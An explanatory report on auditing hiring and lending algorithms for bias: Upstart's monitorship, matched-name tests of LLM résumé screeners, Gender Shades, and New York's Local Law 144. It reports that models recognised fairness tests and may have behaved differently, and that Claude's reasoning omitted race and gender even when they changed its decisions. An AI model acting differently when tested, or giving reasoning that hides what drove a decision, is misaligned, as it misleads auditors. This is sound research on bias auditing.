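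An auditor can greatly reduce the number of queries needed by drawing the same number of applications from every group. Two hundred from each of New York's fourteen intersectional groups would take 2,800 queries. But the auditor then needs to know applicants' race and sex before choosing, and needs 200 real applications from even the smallest group. Tools built on language models may also score the same résumé differently each time. If an auditor runs every résumé five times to average out the variation, the same number of queries covers only a fifth as many résumés.

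### Equally accurate models with unequal results

A less discriminatory alternative can exist because two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group is qualified:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified men who pass | 50 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Unqualified men who pass | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Qualified women who pass | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
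| Unqualified women who pass | 0 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Correct decisions | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Women's impact ratio | 0.43 | 1.00 |

Both models are right 80% of the time. Model A's mistakes favor men and disadvantage women, while model B makes the same number of each kind of mistake for men and women. A developer who compares only their accuracy has no reason to notice this difference or prefer model B.

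Choices like this arise in real models because features overlap. A résumé scorer could estimate reliability from employment gaps, from how long people stayed in their jobs, or from both, and each version would score different applicants wrongly. Someone has to train these versions to find out which are both accurate and fairer, so this search needs more access than any other part of an audit.

Nobody can expect to find the least discriminatory model possible. Laufer and co-authors, whom Cen and colleagues cite, proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve it efficiently in every case. They also showed that a model may be less discriminatory only on the data used to find it. An auditor can realistically look for a less discriminatory model and then check it on new data.

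### The search at Upstart

The most detailed public account of such a search comes from lending. Upstart runs an online platform that assesses loan applicants for banks, using their education as well as their credit history. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that people who attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students were charged more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

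The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) required Upstart to pay up to $1.75 million of the monitor's costs and did not allow the fee to depend on the findings. Upstart could withhold source code and other technical secrets unless the monitor decided that it reasonably needed them. Upstart also agreed to adopt the monitor's recommendations. In return, the two organisations promised not to sue Upstart for lending discrimination while the agreement lasted, unless Upstart refused a recommendation.

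Upstart did not know applicants' race, so Relman Colfax used BISG estimates, weighted by probability. It left out Native American and multiracial applicants because the estimates for them were too unreliable. It then followed the other applicants through three stages: the model predicts whether a borrower will default or repay early, Upstart turns the prediction into an interest rate, and an applicant is refused if that rate is above every eligible lender's maximum. Relman Colfax excluded people who failed the banks' own criteria, so it could attribute any remaining disparity to Upstart.

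The monitor used a threshold of 0.90, stricter than the four-fifths rule, partly because a lender can adjust an automated model and predict the effect more easily than an employer can with most hiring tests. In early 2021 and again a year later, only Black applicants had an approval ratio below 0.90. The monitor found no single variable that seemed to act as a stand-in for race or sex, but its method could not detect combinations of variables that did so inside the model.

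The disparity set off a search for alternatives, which the monitor's third report describes (Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022)):

1. An optimisation program tries many combinations of the model's variables, leaving some out each time.
2. The monitor retrains the model on these combinations, also varying the settings that control how it learns.
3. For each version, it measures accuracy and the disparities between groups.
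4. It rejects versions that are meaningfully less accurate, or that create a large new disparity for another group.

Most versions were not accurate enough or did not reduce the disparity. The monitor focused on two that did better, which it called Model 2 and Model 4. The exact approval ratios are confidential.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
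| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The profit figures wrongly assume that the predictions of Upstart's model are exactly right. Upstart itself would have earned more under either alternative, because it collects a fee for each loan.

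Upstart and the monitor disagreed about how much accuracy an alternative model may lose. To measure a model's error, Upstart divides past loans into several parts, tests the model on each part after training it on the others, and averages the results. The monitor calculated that this average had a standard error of about 10 points. It reasoned that Upstart accepts this much uncertainty whenever it deploys a model, so an alternative whose average error is within 10 points should count as serving the business equally well. By this standard, the monitor would probably have recommended Model 2 but not Model 4.

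The monitor had some further evidence for Model 2, which identified people who would default as well as Upstart's model did. The monitor also trained a simpler pair of models on older loans. The fairer one was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans made afterwards. The later loans were not a fully independent test, because the monitor had used them to help choose which variables to drop.

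Upstart compares two models on the same sets of loans at least 15 times. The company argued that the monitor's approach would make its predictions unacceptably less accurate, and that its lenders and investors are very sensitive to accuracy.

Upstart has the better statistical argument. When both models face the same easy and hard loans, a direct comparison can detect a small but consistent difference that the monitor's 10-point range would hide. The monitor calculated that this range would shrink to about 5 points with 15 tests, so it depends partly on how much testing a company does and not only on how much accuracy the business can give up. But the monitor was right that a difference can be real and still too small to matter. A company's existing model is already tuned to its chosen measure of accuracy, so alternatives usually score a little worse, and a lender that insists on equal accuracy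 will rarely adopt one. The most sensible solution seems to be setting a limit in advance, as some lenders do, such as a 5% drop in a standard accuracy measure.

The two sides never settled this. Upstart had also replaced its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor recommended using its own method on future models rather than adopting Model 2. According to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for triggering a search. Upstart planned to use its newest search technique mainly when a ratio is below 0.80. In that technique, a second model detects disparities and feeds them back to the first. In a joint statement with the other parties, Upstart said its own approach could substantially reduce disparities in approvals, but the monitor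 did not check this.

Under a 2020 letter about Upstart's use of AI, the CFPB had also required the company to research less discriminatory models. But outsiders learned what such a search involves only because Upstart let the monitor retrain its model.

### Estimating the trade-off from small models

People who sue an employer over its hiring tool may not get this kind of access. In a disparate impact case, they have to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists, but they may lack both the money and the data to train a comparable model. Cen and colleagues propose that plaintiffs train much smaller models to estimate what is achievable.

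The method measures accuracy by loss, which is low when a model gives high probabilities to what happens. It measures disparity by Δ, the difference between two groups' average predicted scores. Plotting the lowest loss that any model of a given size can reach at each value of Δ produces a curve called the Pareto frontier. If the employer's model is well above the curve, another model could be just as accurate with a smaller disparity.

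Cen and colleagues derived a formula for an upper bound on this curve. Slightly rearranged, and with u = C₇ − Δ, it is:

loss(Δ) = C₁ + C₂ × (1/N^C₃ + 1/D^C₄) + C₅ × [ C₆ × (u/(2(1 − u)) − log(1 − u)) + (1 − C₆) × ((1 − u)/(2u) − log u) ]

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of training examples. They appear only in the second term, so a larger model or more data lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. The constants C₅, C₆ and C₇ determine the shape, and they depend on the people and decisions involved.

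The claimant first trains a set of small models, adding a penalty for disparity to the usual training goal and varying its strength between models. The most accurate model at each level of disparity marks a point on the curve for small models. The claimant then finds the seven constants that best fit these points and puts the size of the employer's model and dataset into the formula to predict the curve at that size. If the employer's model has a disparity (Δ) of 0.12 and the predicted curve reaches the same loss at 0.04, a model with a third of the disparity should be possible.

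The employer would have to give the auditor some test data, a small sample of its training data, and estimates of N and D, but it could keep the model secret. Because there are seven constants, Cen and colleagues say that as few as seven good small models could be enough.

They tested the formula only on synthetic data, with 10,000 invented people, 20 features and two groups. They trained models of several sizes, using 100 penalty strengths and three runs for each, but did not vary the amount of data. One set of constants described the results for all the sizes well, though not perfectly, and other sets fitted about as well. Describing models that are already trained is also easier than predicting the results of a much larger one.

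Cen and colleagues call the method conservative because the small models are never quite the best possible and the formula gives an upper bound. A claimant is therefore likely to underestimate how much fairer a model could be. But the paper also suggests that a claimant might choose a curve lying entirely below the observed points, which would raise the estimate. An employer's expert would attack that choice. No one knows whether a court would accept a curve as proof that an alternative exists. Cen and colleagues also mention a more modest use, which is to persuade a judge to order access to the real model.

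### Why companies refuse access

Developers who refuse access usually cite trade secrecy. They argue in court that sharing a model or its training data would give away their business, and Cen and colleagues note that judges have been reluctant to order it. Access is even harder to get when the developer is a vendor that isn't a party to the case. The worry has some basis, because the more an auditor can see of a system, the closer they are to being able to rebuild it. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act, Google also argued that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than reading its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

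Privacy is a good reason to protect applicants' records, since a work history can identify someone even without a name, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold code. Companies also fear that an audit will produce evidence against them. Upstart's agreement stated that the monitor's work created no lawyer-client privilege, so a court might have ordered the work released. This made the promise not to sue especially valuable to Upstart. The parties also agreed to try to keep any suggestion of legal liability out of the public reports.

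Raji and colleagues surveyed audits in finance, health care, environmental protection and other fields, and found that every system gave auditors some way to see confidential information, such as a right to enter a building and inspect the records. Confidentiality is therefore a better reason to put safeguards on auditors' access than to deny it.

Confidentiality terms are the simplest safeguard. Upstart's monitor could not publish its specific test results or trade in the company's shares. It gave the parties full reports and the public an edited version, so outside readers can't check how large the disparities were. The monitor also said the precautions made testing much slower than it is inside a company or at a regulator.

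A company can also keep the model on its own premises and let auditors work there and take away only their results. Casper and colleagues recommend such secure facilities. They also describe a remote version, in which auditors can run any test on the model through an interface but can't copy its weights. This would allow nearly every test that full access to the model does, though auditors would still have to ask for the training data and code.

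Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need for trust on both sides. The company first publishes a digital fingerprint of its model, which commits it to that version without revealing the weights. It then runs the model on a set of applications and produces a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical certificate that the model with this fingerprint gave these results. Anyone can check the certificate without seeing the model. Researchers have built such proofs for fairness tests on small models, but producing them takes far more computing power than running the model, which makes them difficult to use for large models. In the résumé example, a proof could confirm that the employer's real model produced the ratio of 0.74, but not that the applications were genuine or that an employment gap is related to job performance.

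## Testing a system from outside

When a company won't share its records, an outsider can test its system by submitting applications and examining the results. The main technique is the matched-input test, in which an auditor submits inputs that differ only in a signal of race or gender, such as a name, and compares the outputs. If the outputs consistently differ, the signal is the cause, because everything else was the same. An outcome table, such as PwC's, can't establish the cause of a difference. PwC's table shows that Asian applicants passed less often than White applicants, but they were different people with different applications.

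### Paired job applications

Economists used the method on employers long before anyone tried it on software. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, some with distinctively White names and others with distinctively Black names. The résumés with White names got about 50% more callbacks, a gap of 3.2 percentage points.

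Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, did this on a much larger scale. They sent more than 83,000 invented applications to jobs across the country at 108 of the largest American employers, assigning names and other details at random. A Black name lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and the most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Men and women heard back about equally often on average, but J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States* explains that some firms favoured women and others favoured men.

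*A Discrimination Report Card* (2024) later named and graded 97 of the employers. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary (2024), the firms with the worst grade favoured White applicants by an estimated 24%, and those with the best grade by 3%. The researchers graded the firms in broad bands because the estimate for any one firm was noisy. Auditors can send a firm only a limited number of invented applications before a recruiter grows suspicious, but they can query software thousands of times.

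### Changing the name on a résumé

To adapt the method to software, an auditor makes copies of a résumé and gives each one a name held mostly by people of one race and sex. The auditor submits each copy with the same job description and compares the results pair by pair. If the system answers yes or no, only the pairs with different answers contribute to any gap between the groups.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, one with a White name and one with a Black name, and asked whether to call each candidate. In 953 pairs it said yes only to the White name, and in 443 only to the Black name. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance. With b and c for the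 two counts:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation here, even though the name made no difference in 94% of the pairs.

*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes a much-quoted 2024 test that used embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. Wilson and Caliskan combined 554 résumés with 80 first names and compared them with 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. For each job, they took the 10% of résumés most similar to the description and checked whether one group's names were over-represented. White names did better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Black men's names never did better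 than White men's.

These figures are shares of the 27 tests Wilson and Caliskan ran for race and the 27 they ran for gender, and don't measure how large the gaps were. To reflect the American population, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names, so the models may have partly favoured familiar names.

### Later tests of chat models

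Chat models can also act as recruiters, and most of the later audits use them this way, though their findings differ on who benefits. In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers describe their own experiment, in which models scored résumés. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview each candidate. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, compared several ways of asking, and Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked for salary estimates.

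| Audit | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxDev | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two others | Score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 | All five score women higher, and most score Black men lower than White men |
| Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models | Decide whom to interview, partly from 111 real IT résumés | Little or no gap with simple prompts, but gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black candidates and women with realistic ones |
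| Gao and colleagues | 14 models from 2023 to 2026 | Decide whom to call, from 24,024 pairs for race and 48,048 for gender | GPT-3.5 favours White names and men; nine of 13 newer models favour Black names, and ten of 12 favour women |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two others | Answer 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage | None of 36 planned comparisons is significant after correction |
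| Keita and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and three others | Estimate salaries from 29,808 versions of 2,484 résumés | Men's estimates are 1.0% to 2.8% higher; differences by race are less consistent |

Most of these effects are small, but averaging by race alone can hide some of them. In the VoxDev experiment, GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points above White men, White women 0.22 above and Black men 0.30 below. If the four groups are the same size, Black candidates trail White candidates by only about 0.07 points on average, because Black women's lead over White women offsets about half of Black men's shortfall against White men. Small differences in score also matter near a cutoff. If an employer advanced everyone with at least 80 points, a Black man's chance of advancing would be 1.4 percentage points lower than a White man's, and a Black woman's would be 1.7 percentage points higher.

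### Why the results conflict

The age of the model explains some of the disagreement. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White or male candidates. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues also found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. They suspect this comes from the later stages of training, when developers try to correct bias.

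But the apparent reversal since 2023 is based on a single older model, GPT-3.5, whose behaviour depends on the task. It favoured men when deciding whom to call and estimating salaries, but scored women's résumés higher. GPT-4o-mini is also inconsistent. In *Fragile preferences*, it picked the woman from a pair of candidates 54.8% of the time, but in one of the comparisons by Keita and colleagues it estimated men's salaries about $900 higher. This may be because models learn about actual pay gaps from their training text, while developers concentrate on correcting hiring decisions.

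The surrounding details of a prompt can matter even more. Karvonen and Marks told every model not to discriminate, and this worked when the prompt only described the task. They then added a company's name, location and culture, taken from Meta's careers page. With these details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Deleting Meta's language about diversity, which the researchers suspected was the cause, made little difference.

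An auditor who read only the models' explanations would have missed the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found no mention of either in its reasoning.

Some of the disagreement comes from what the auditors changed. Keita and colleagues gave women's résumés words such as "empathetic" and "people manager", and men's résumés words such as "decisive" and "technical lead". Their main result therefore combines the effect of a candidate's gender with the effect of different descriptions. To separate them, the researchers took 300 résumés and tried each name with both sets of words. The figures below are invented to show the calculation:

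| | Words from the women's version | Words from the men's version |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's name, title and pronouns | $80,000 | $81,100 |
| Man's name, title and pronouns | $80,900 | $82,000 |

Changing the name, title and pronouns accounts for $900 of the $2,000 gap, and changing the words accounts for the other $1,100. In the real experiment, the men's words raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role. The men's names, titles and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. The headline figure of 1.0% to 2.8% therefore overstates the effect of gender alone.

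*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with a nameless version and found that some models lowered the score when any name appeared, while others raised it. Names can also make results less stable without consistently hurting one group, as *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found in nearly a million résumé summaries.

### Errors that the test itself can create

When a model compares candidates side by side, their order can affect its choice more than who they are. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose between a man and a woman and picked the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. An auditor who always listed the man first would mistake this position effect for a gender effect. Running every comparison in both orders prevents this mistake.

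A model may also recognise the test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked five models to rank four applications that were identical except for names signalling different races. The models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They may have tied the applications because they were nearly identical, rather than to hide a preference, since they also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood.

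The researchers therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, rotating the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. The models' output then mentioned, unprompted, being in a fairness test only 2% of the time. Race still had no detectable effect on the rankings. Being listed first raised an application's rank by about a tenth of a place, roughly twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference was within the margin of error.

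A null result is only convincing if the test could have found a gap. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting disparities in the medical triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. With extra data, they could rule out a hiring penalty of more than about 0.05 places, but not penalties of that size in lending or triage. They also caught a mistake in their own work. In one rerun, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, but the names being compared had been attached to different applications. When they compared the same applications, the gap was only 0.01.

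An auditor can overstate bias by trying prompts until one produces a disparity. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) did this openly to find examples worth investigating. When a scenario showed no significant difference, they rewrote it up to three times, and they ended with 506 scenarios that showed one. They warn that this method doesn't measure how common bias is. Commercial auditors need to fix their prompts in advance, or at least report every prompt they tried.

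On this evidence, names probably have little average effect on current chat models when the prompt is simple. Vohra and Ravikiran's test is the most careful of those on newer models, but it used very short prompts and only 12 basic profiles in each field. It does not show whether the realistic details that Karvonen and Marks added would bring the gaps back.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

To test a system that analyses photographs, where there is no name to change, an auditor can assemble a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with known answers and enough examples from every group. Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft did this in Gender Shades, their 2018 study of commercial face analysis. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, of whom 44.6% were women and 46.4% had darker skin. They then submitted the photographs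 to the systems through interfaces that any software developer could use.

The first four columns of figures below show the percentage of faces whose gender each product got wrong in 2017. The last column shows the error rate for darker-skinned women in August 2018, when Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a study published in 2019.

| | Darker women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Lighter men, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
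|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Overall error rates in 2017 were only about 6% to 12%, so a single figure for each product would have hidden how badly it did on darker-skinned women. Unlike a name swap, a benchmark doesn't isolate the cause of the errors. The photographs also differed in lighting and image quality, which could have explained some of them. The improvement by 2018 shows that the companies could fix most of the problem, whatever its cause.

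Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, two months before naming them in public. All three released new versions within about seven months. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies not named in the first study, and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos. The contrast suggests that naming a company pushes it to improve. But nobody had run the test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too.

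The companies had not seen the photographs, so they couldn't have trained their new versions on them. But they could still report their progress in flattering ways. IBM announced an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, counting only the faces that its software classified with at least 99% confidence. The researchers had measured an error rate of 17.0%.

IBM left the face recognition business in 2020, and Microsoft began withdrawing gender classification in 2022. Much of the concern has moved to software that checks whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that, depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for White ones. A vendor that has fixed a disparity in one task may therefore still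 have a serious one in another.

### Testing one decision at a time

Benchmarks and name swaps usually produce an average for each group. A rejected applicant may want to know whether race or gender changed one particular decision. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a way to check this, published in August 2026:

1. Divide the information about a candidate into legitimate qualifications and signals of race, sex or age.
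2. Replace those signals with the values of the most favoured group, and leave the qualifications alone.
3. Submit the changed application to the same system and subtract the new score from the original.
4. Flag the decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 60 and a woman's application scores 55 but her changed application scores 65, the shift is −10 and the method flags her rejection. A candidate whose score rises from 20 to 30 has the same shift, but the method doesn't flag her rejection because the system would have rejected her anyway.

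Barach tested the method on simple models rather than a hiring product. He trained them on two standard research datasets, the census incomes and the reoffending records that ProPublica had analysed, and deliberately let them use race and other protected characteristics. On the income data, which stood in for hiring, the changes reversed 8.0% of decisions. Only 0.9% were rejections that would have become acceptances. A reviewer who first checked the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would have found 55% of the candidates harmed in this way.

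Barach reports a detection score of 0.963, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because he defines a biased decision as one that the method's own changes reverse. The score therefore measures how well the size of a shift predicts whether that shift crosses the cutoff. It doesn't show that the flagged decisions were unfair by any independent standard.

The method's explanations can also be inaccurate. In Barach's main example, the change raises a rejected candidate's score by about 38 points, but the listed effects of sex, age and race add up to only 21.5. The method calculates these effects using a simplified copy of the model, which can behave differently from the real one. Reversing every flagged decision raised women's impact ratio only from 0.08 to 0.45, because education and working hours, which the method treats as qualifications, differ between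 men and women in the data.

### What artificial inputs miss

The same problem affects every matched-input test. The résumé tool described earlier takes points off for a gap in employment. Changing the name from a man's to a woman's but not the gap would leave the score the same, so the test would reveal no problem. Yet women's impact ratio with real applicants was 0.74. A matched test can detect unequal treatment of otherwise identical people, but it cannot detect a rule that treats everyone alike and excludes more women.

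A name is also a poor proxy for race. It may suggest social class, age or nationality, and a model may not associate it with the race the auditor intended. When Keita and colleagues asked models to identify the group in each résumé, they were right at least 98.5% of the time for the Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab versions, but only 48% of the time for the Native American versions. The résumés also listed affiliations such as clubs, so a name alone would probably be a weaker signal for some groups.

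Real applications carry many signals of race besides names, and an auditor who changes only names will miss the effects of the others. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, studied software that removes signals of race from police reports before California prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. State law requires it to remove names, skin colour and explicit mentions of race. Also removing locations and other physical descriptions eliminated 43.1% of the remaining information that a model could use to predict race. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates linked to historically Black universities even when the résumé had no name.

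Invented or borrowed résumés may also differ from those an employer receives. The résumés Keita and colleagues used reportedly came from a commercial résumé-building site. If few test résumés are near the cutoff, a biased score will change few decisions, while a real pool with many borderline candidates could show a much larger gap. The test could just as easily show a larger gap than the real pool, so its result is not an estimate of how many people a tool has harmed.

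Most of these audits also tested a general model rather than an employer's product. A vendor may add its own instructions, hide names before scoring, or combine the model with other software. Kyra Wilson said of systems that companies keep private, "we are limited to analyzing how they work by approximating real-world systems" (University of Washington, 2024). A vendor or employer can avoid this problem by letting an auditor test the actual product with the instructions and settings used for real applicants.

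Commercial auditors can use artificial inputs when a tool is new or the client has too few records, and New York accepts test data in some of these cases. Auditors publish so little about their methods that it is hard to tell how often they use matched pairs. Where real records exist, they work best in combination with matched inputs. The records can show which jobs have a disparity, and matched inputs can then test possible causes, such as names, employment gaps and universities.

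An auditor who has only matched pairs should not rely on the four-fifths rule. Suppose a tool shortlists 56% of résumés with White names. Its impact ratio would fall below 0.8 only if it shortlisted fewer than 45% of the same résumés with Black names. A gap of 2 points, about the size that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5, would give a ratio of 0.96. The tool would pass, even though the test had shown that it rejected some people because of their names.

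## New York City's compulsory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish information about how real applicants fared, which a matched-input test cannot show even if it finds that a tool reacts to a name. The City Council passed the law in November 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection held two rounds of public comment on the detailed rules and began enforcement on July 5, 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), no other government had required bias audits of commercial algorithms before.

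### Which tools the law covers

The definition comes partly from the statute and partly from the department's rules and guidance, all of which are in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021). An employer needs an audit if all of these are true:

- The tool predicts how well people will do or sorts them into groups, and a computer chose at least some of its inputs and their weights. A checklist whose points a manager set by hand doesn't count.
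- It produces a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. Software that only transcribes interviews doesn't count.
- The employer uses it to screen people who have applied for a specific job, or employees seeking promotion. Searching a résumé bank for people to invite doesn't count.
- The employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's.
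- The job is at an office in the city at least part of the time, or is remote but attached to an office there. Employment agencies in the city are covered wherever the job is.

The fourth condition depends on the employer, not the software. Suppose two employers buy the same tool and both give its score 40% of the weight in a decision. One gives 30% to a recruiter's rating and 30% to a typing test, so the score has the most weight and the employer needs an audit. The other gives 60% to the recruiter's rating and needs no audit, although the score matters just as much to its applicants.

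The statute refers to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The department added the narrower test when it wrote the rules. Gerchick and colleagues, citing research by Groves and colleagues, say that industry lobbying shaped the definition.

### What the auditor has to do

The employer is responsible for having an audit no more than a year old. A vendor can arrange one for its customers, but the city holds only employers and employment agencies responsible for complying. The auditor must not have helped develop or sell the tool, and must not have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them.

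The auditor calculates selection or scoring rates and impact ratios for the two sexes, the seven racial and ethnic groups, and the fourteen combinations, for a total of up to 23 ratios. If the tool sorts people into types, such as leadership styles, the auditor repeats the calculation for each type.

Auditors can omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and publish the group's size and rate. In the city's invented example described earlier, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, who make up about 0.7% of the applicants. An auditor could omit that ratio, leaving only ratios above 0.8 in the table, but readers could still calculate it from the published rates.

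The auditor should normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection gives three examples of when an employer or agency can rely on something else:

| Situation | Its own records alone | Records pooled from several employers | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has never used the tool | None exist | Yes | Yes |
| It has used the tool for six months and has too few records | No | Yes, if it contributes its own | Yes |
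| It has used the tool for three years and has enough records | Yes | Yes, if it contributes its own | No |

Records are enough if they allow a "statistically significant" audit, but the department never defined that term and leaves the decision to the auditor. The department also sets no minimum contribution to a pool. An employer could add 50 applications to a pool of 100,000 and rely on the result, even if the other employers were hiring for completely different jobs.

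The rules set no quality requirements for test data. The auditor only has to explain why historical data were not available and how the test data came about. The department said it wanted to let good practice develop in a fast-moving field.

### No pass mark

Local Law 144 does not prohibit an employer from using a tool because of its audit results, however poor they are. The city's guidance confirms that the law requires no particular action in response to an audit, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

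One of the department's own examples of a correct audit shows large disparities. An imaginary employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median. The ratio for Asian women is 0.33, and ten of the fourteen intersectional ratios are below 0.8.

Before using a tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website, or a link to one. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, and the rates and ratios. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool, and keep all of this information posted for six months after it last uses the tool. It doesn't have to publish the auditor's full report.

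An employer must tell applicants who live in the city that it will use a tool, and what the tool assesses, at least ten business days beforehand. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group that had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in a year, objected that the wait would delay urgent hiring. The city's later guidance largely removed this problem by letting an employer post one general notice on its website and, after ten business days, use the tool for any job. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

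The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and for each additional violation on the same day. Each later violation costs between $500 and $1,500. Each day a tool is used without a valid audit counts as a separate violation, as does each failure to notify an applicant. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for 365 days. This figure seems to cover one unaudited tool, and fines for missing notices could add to it. They point out that a discrimination case can cost an employer much more, and that a published audit may supply the evidence for one.

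### Null compliance

Few employers published audit results at first. By September 2023, Fleischer-Black had found only five companies that had done so, even with tips from lawyers and auditors (*NYC AI Audit Law*).

In a larger search about five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and look through the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

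Wright and colleagues explain that outsiders can't tell whether the other 95% were breaking the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use an automated tool, or may have decided its tool isn't covered. It may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the audit somewhere obscure, or had one done and kept the results private to avoid legal trouble. Only some of these explanations are lawful. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit can't be counted as a violation because an outsider doesn't know whether the employer needed one.

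The 5% figure therefore measures only visible compliance, and the rate of violation can't be calculated from it. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and compared this with an industry report's finding that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Some of that software does nothing that the law covers, so far fewer audits may be missing than the comparison suggests.

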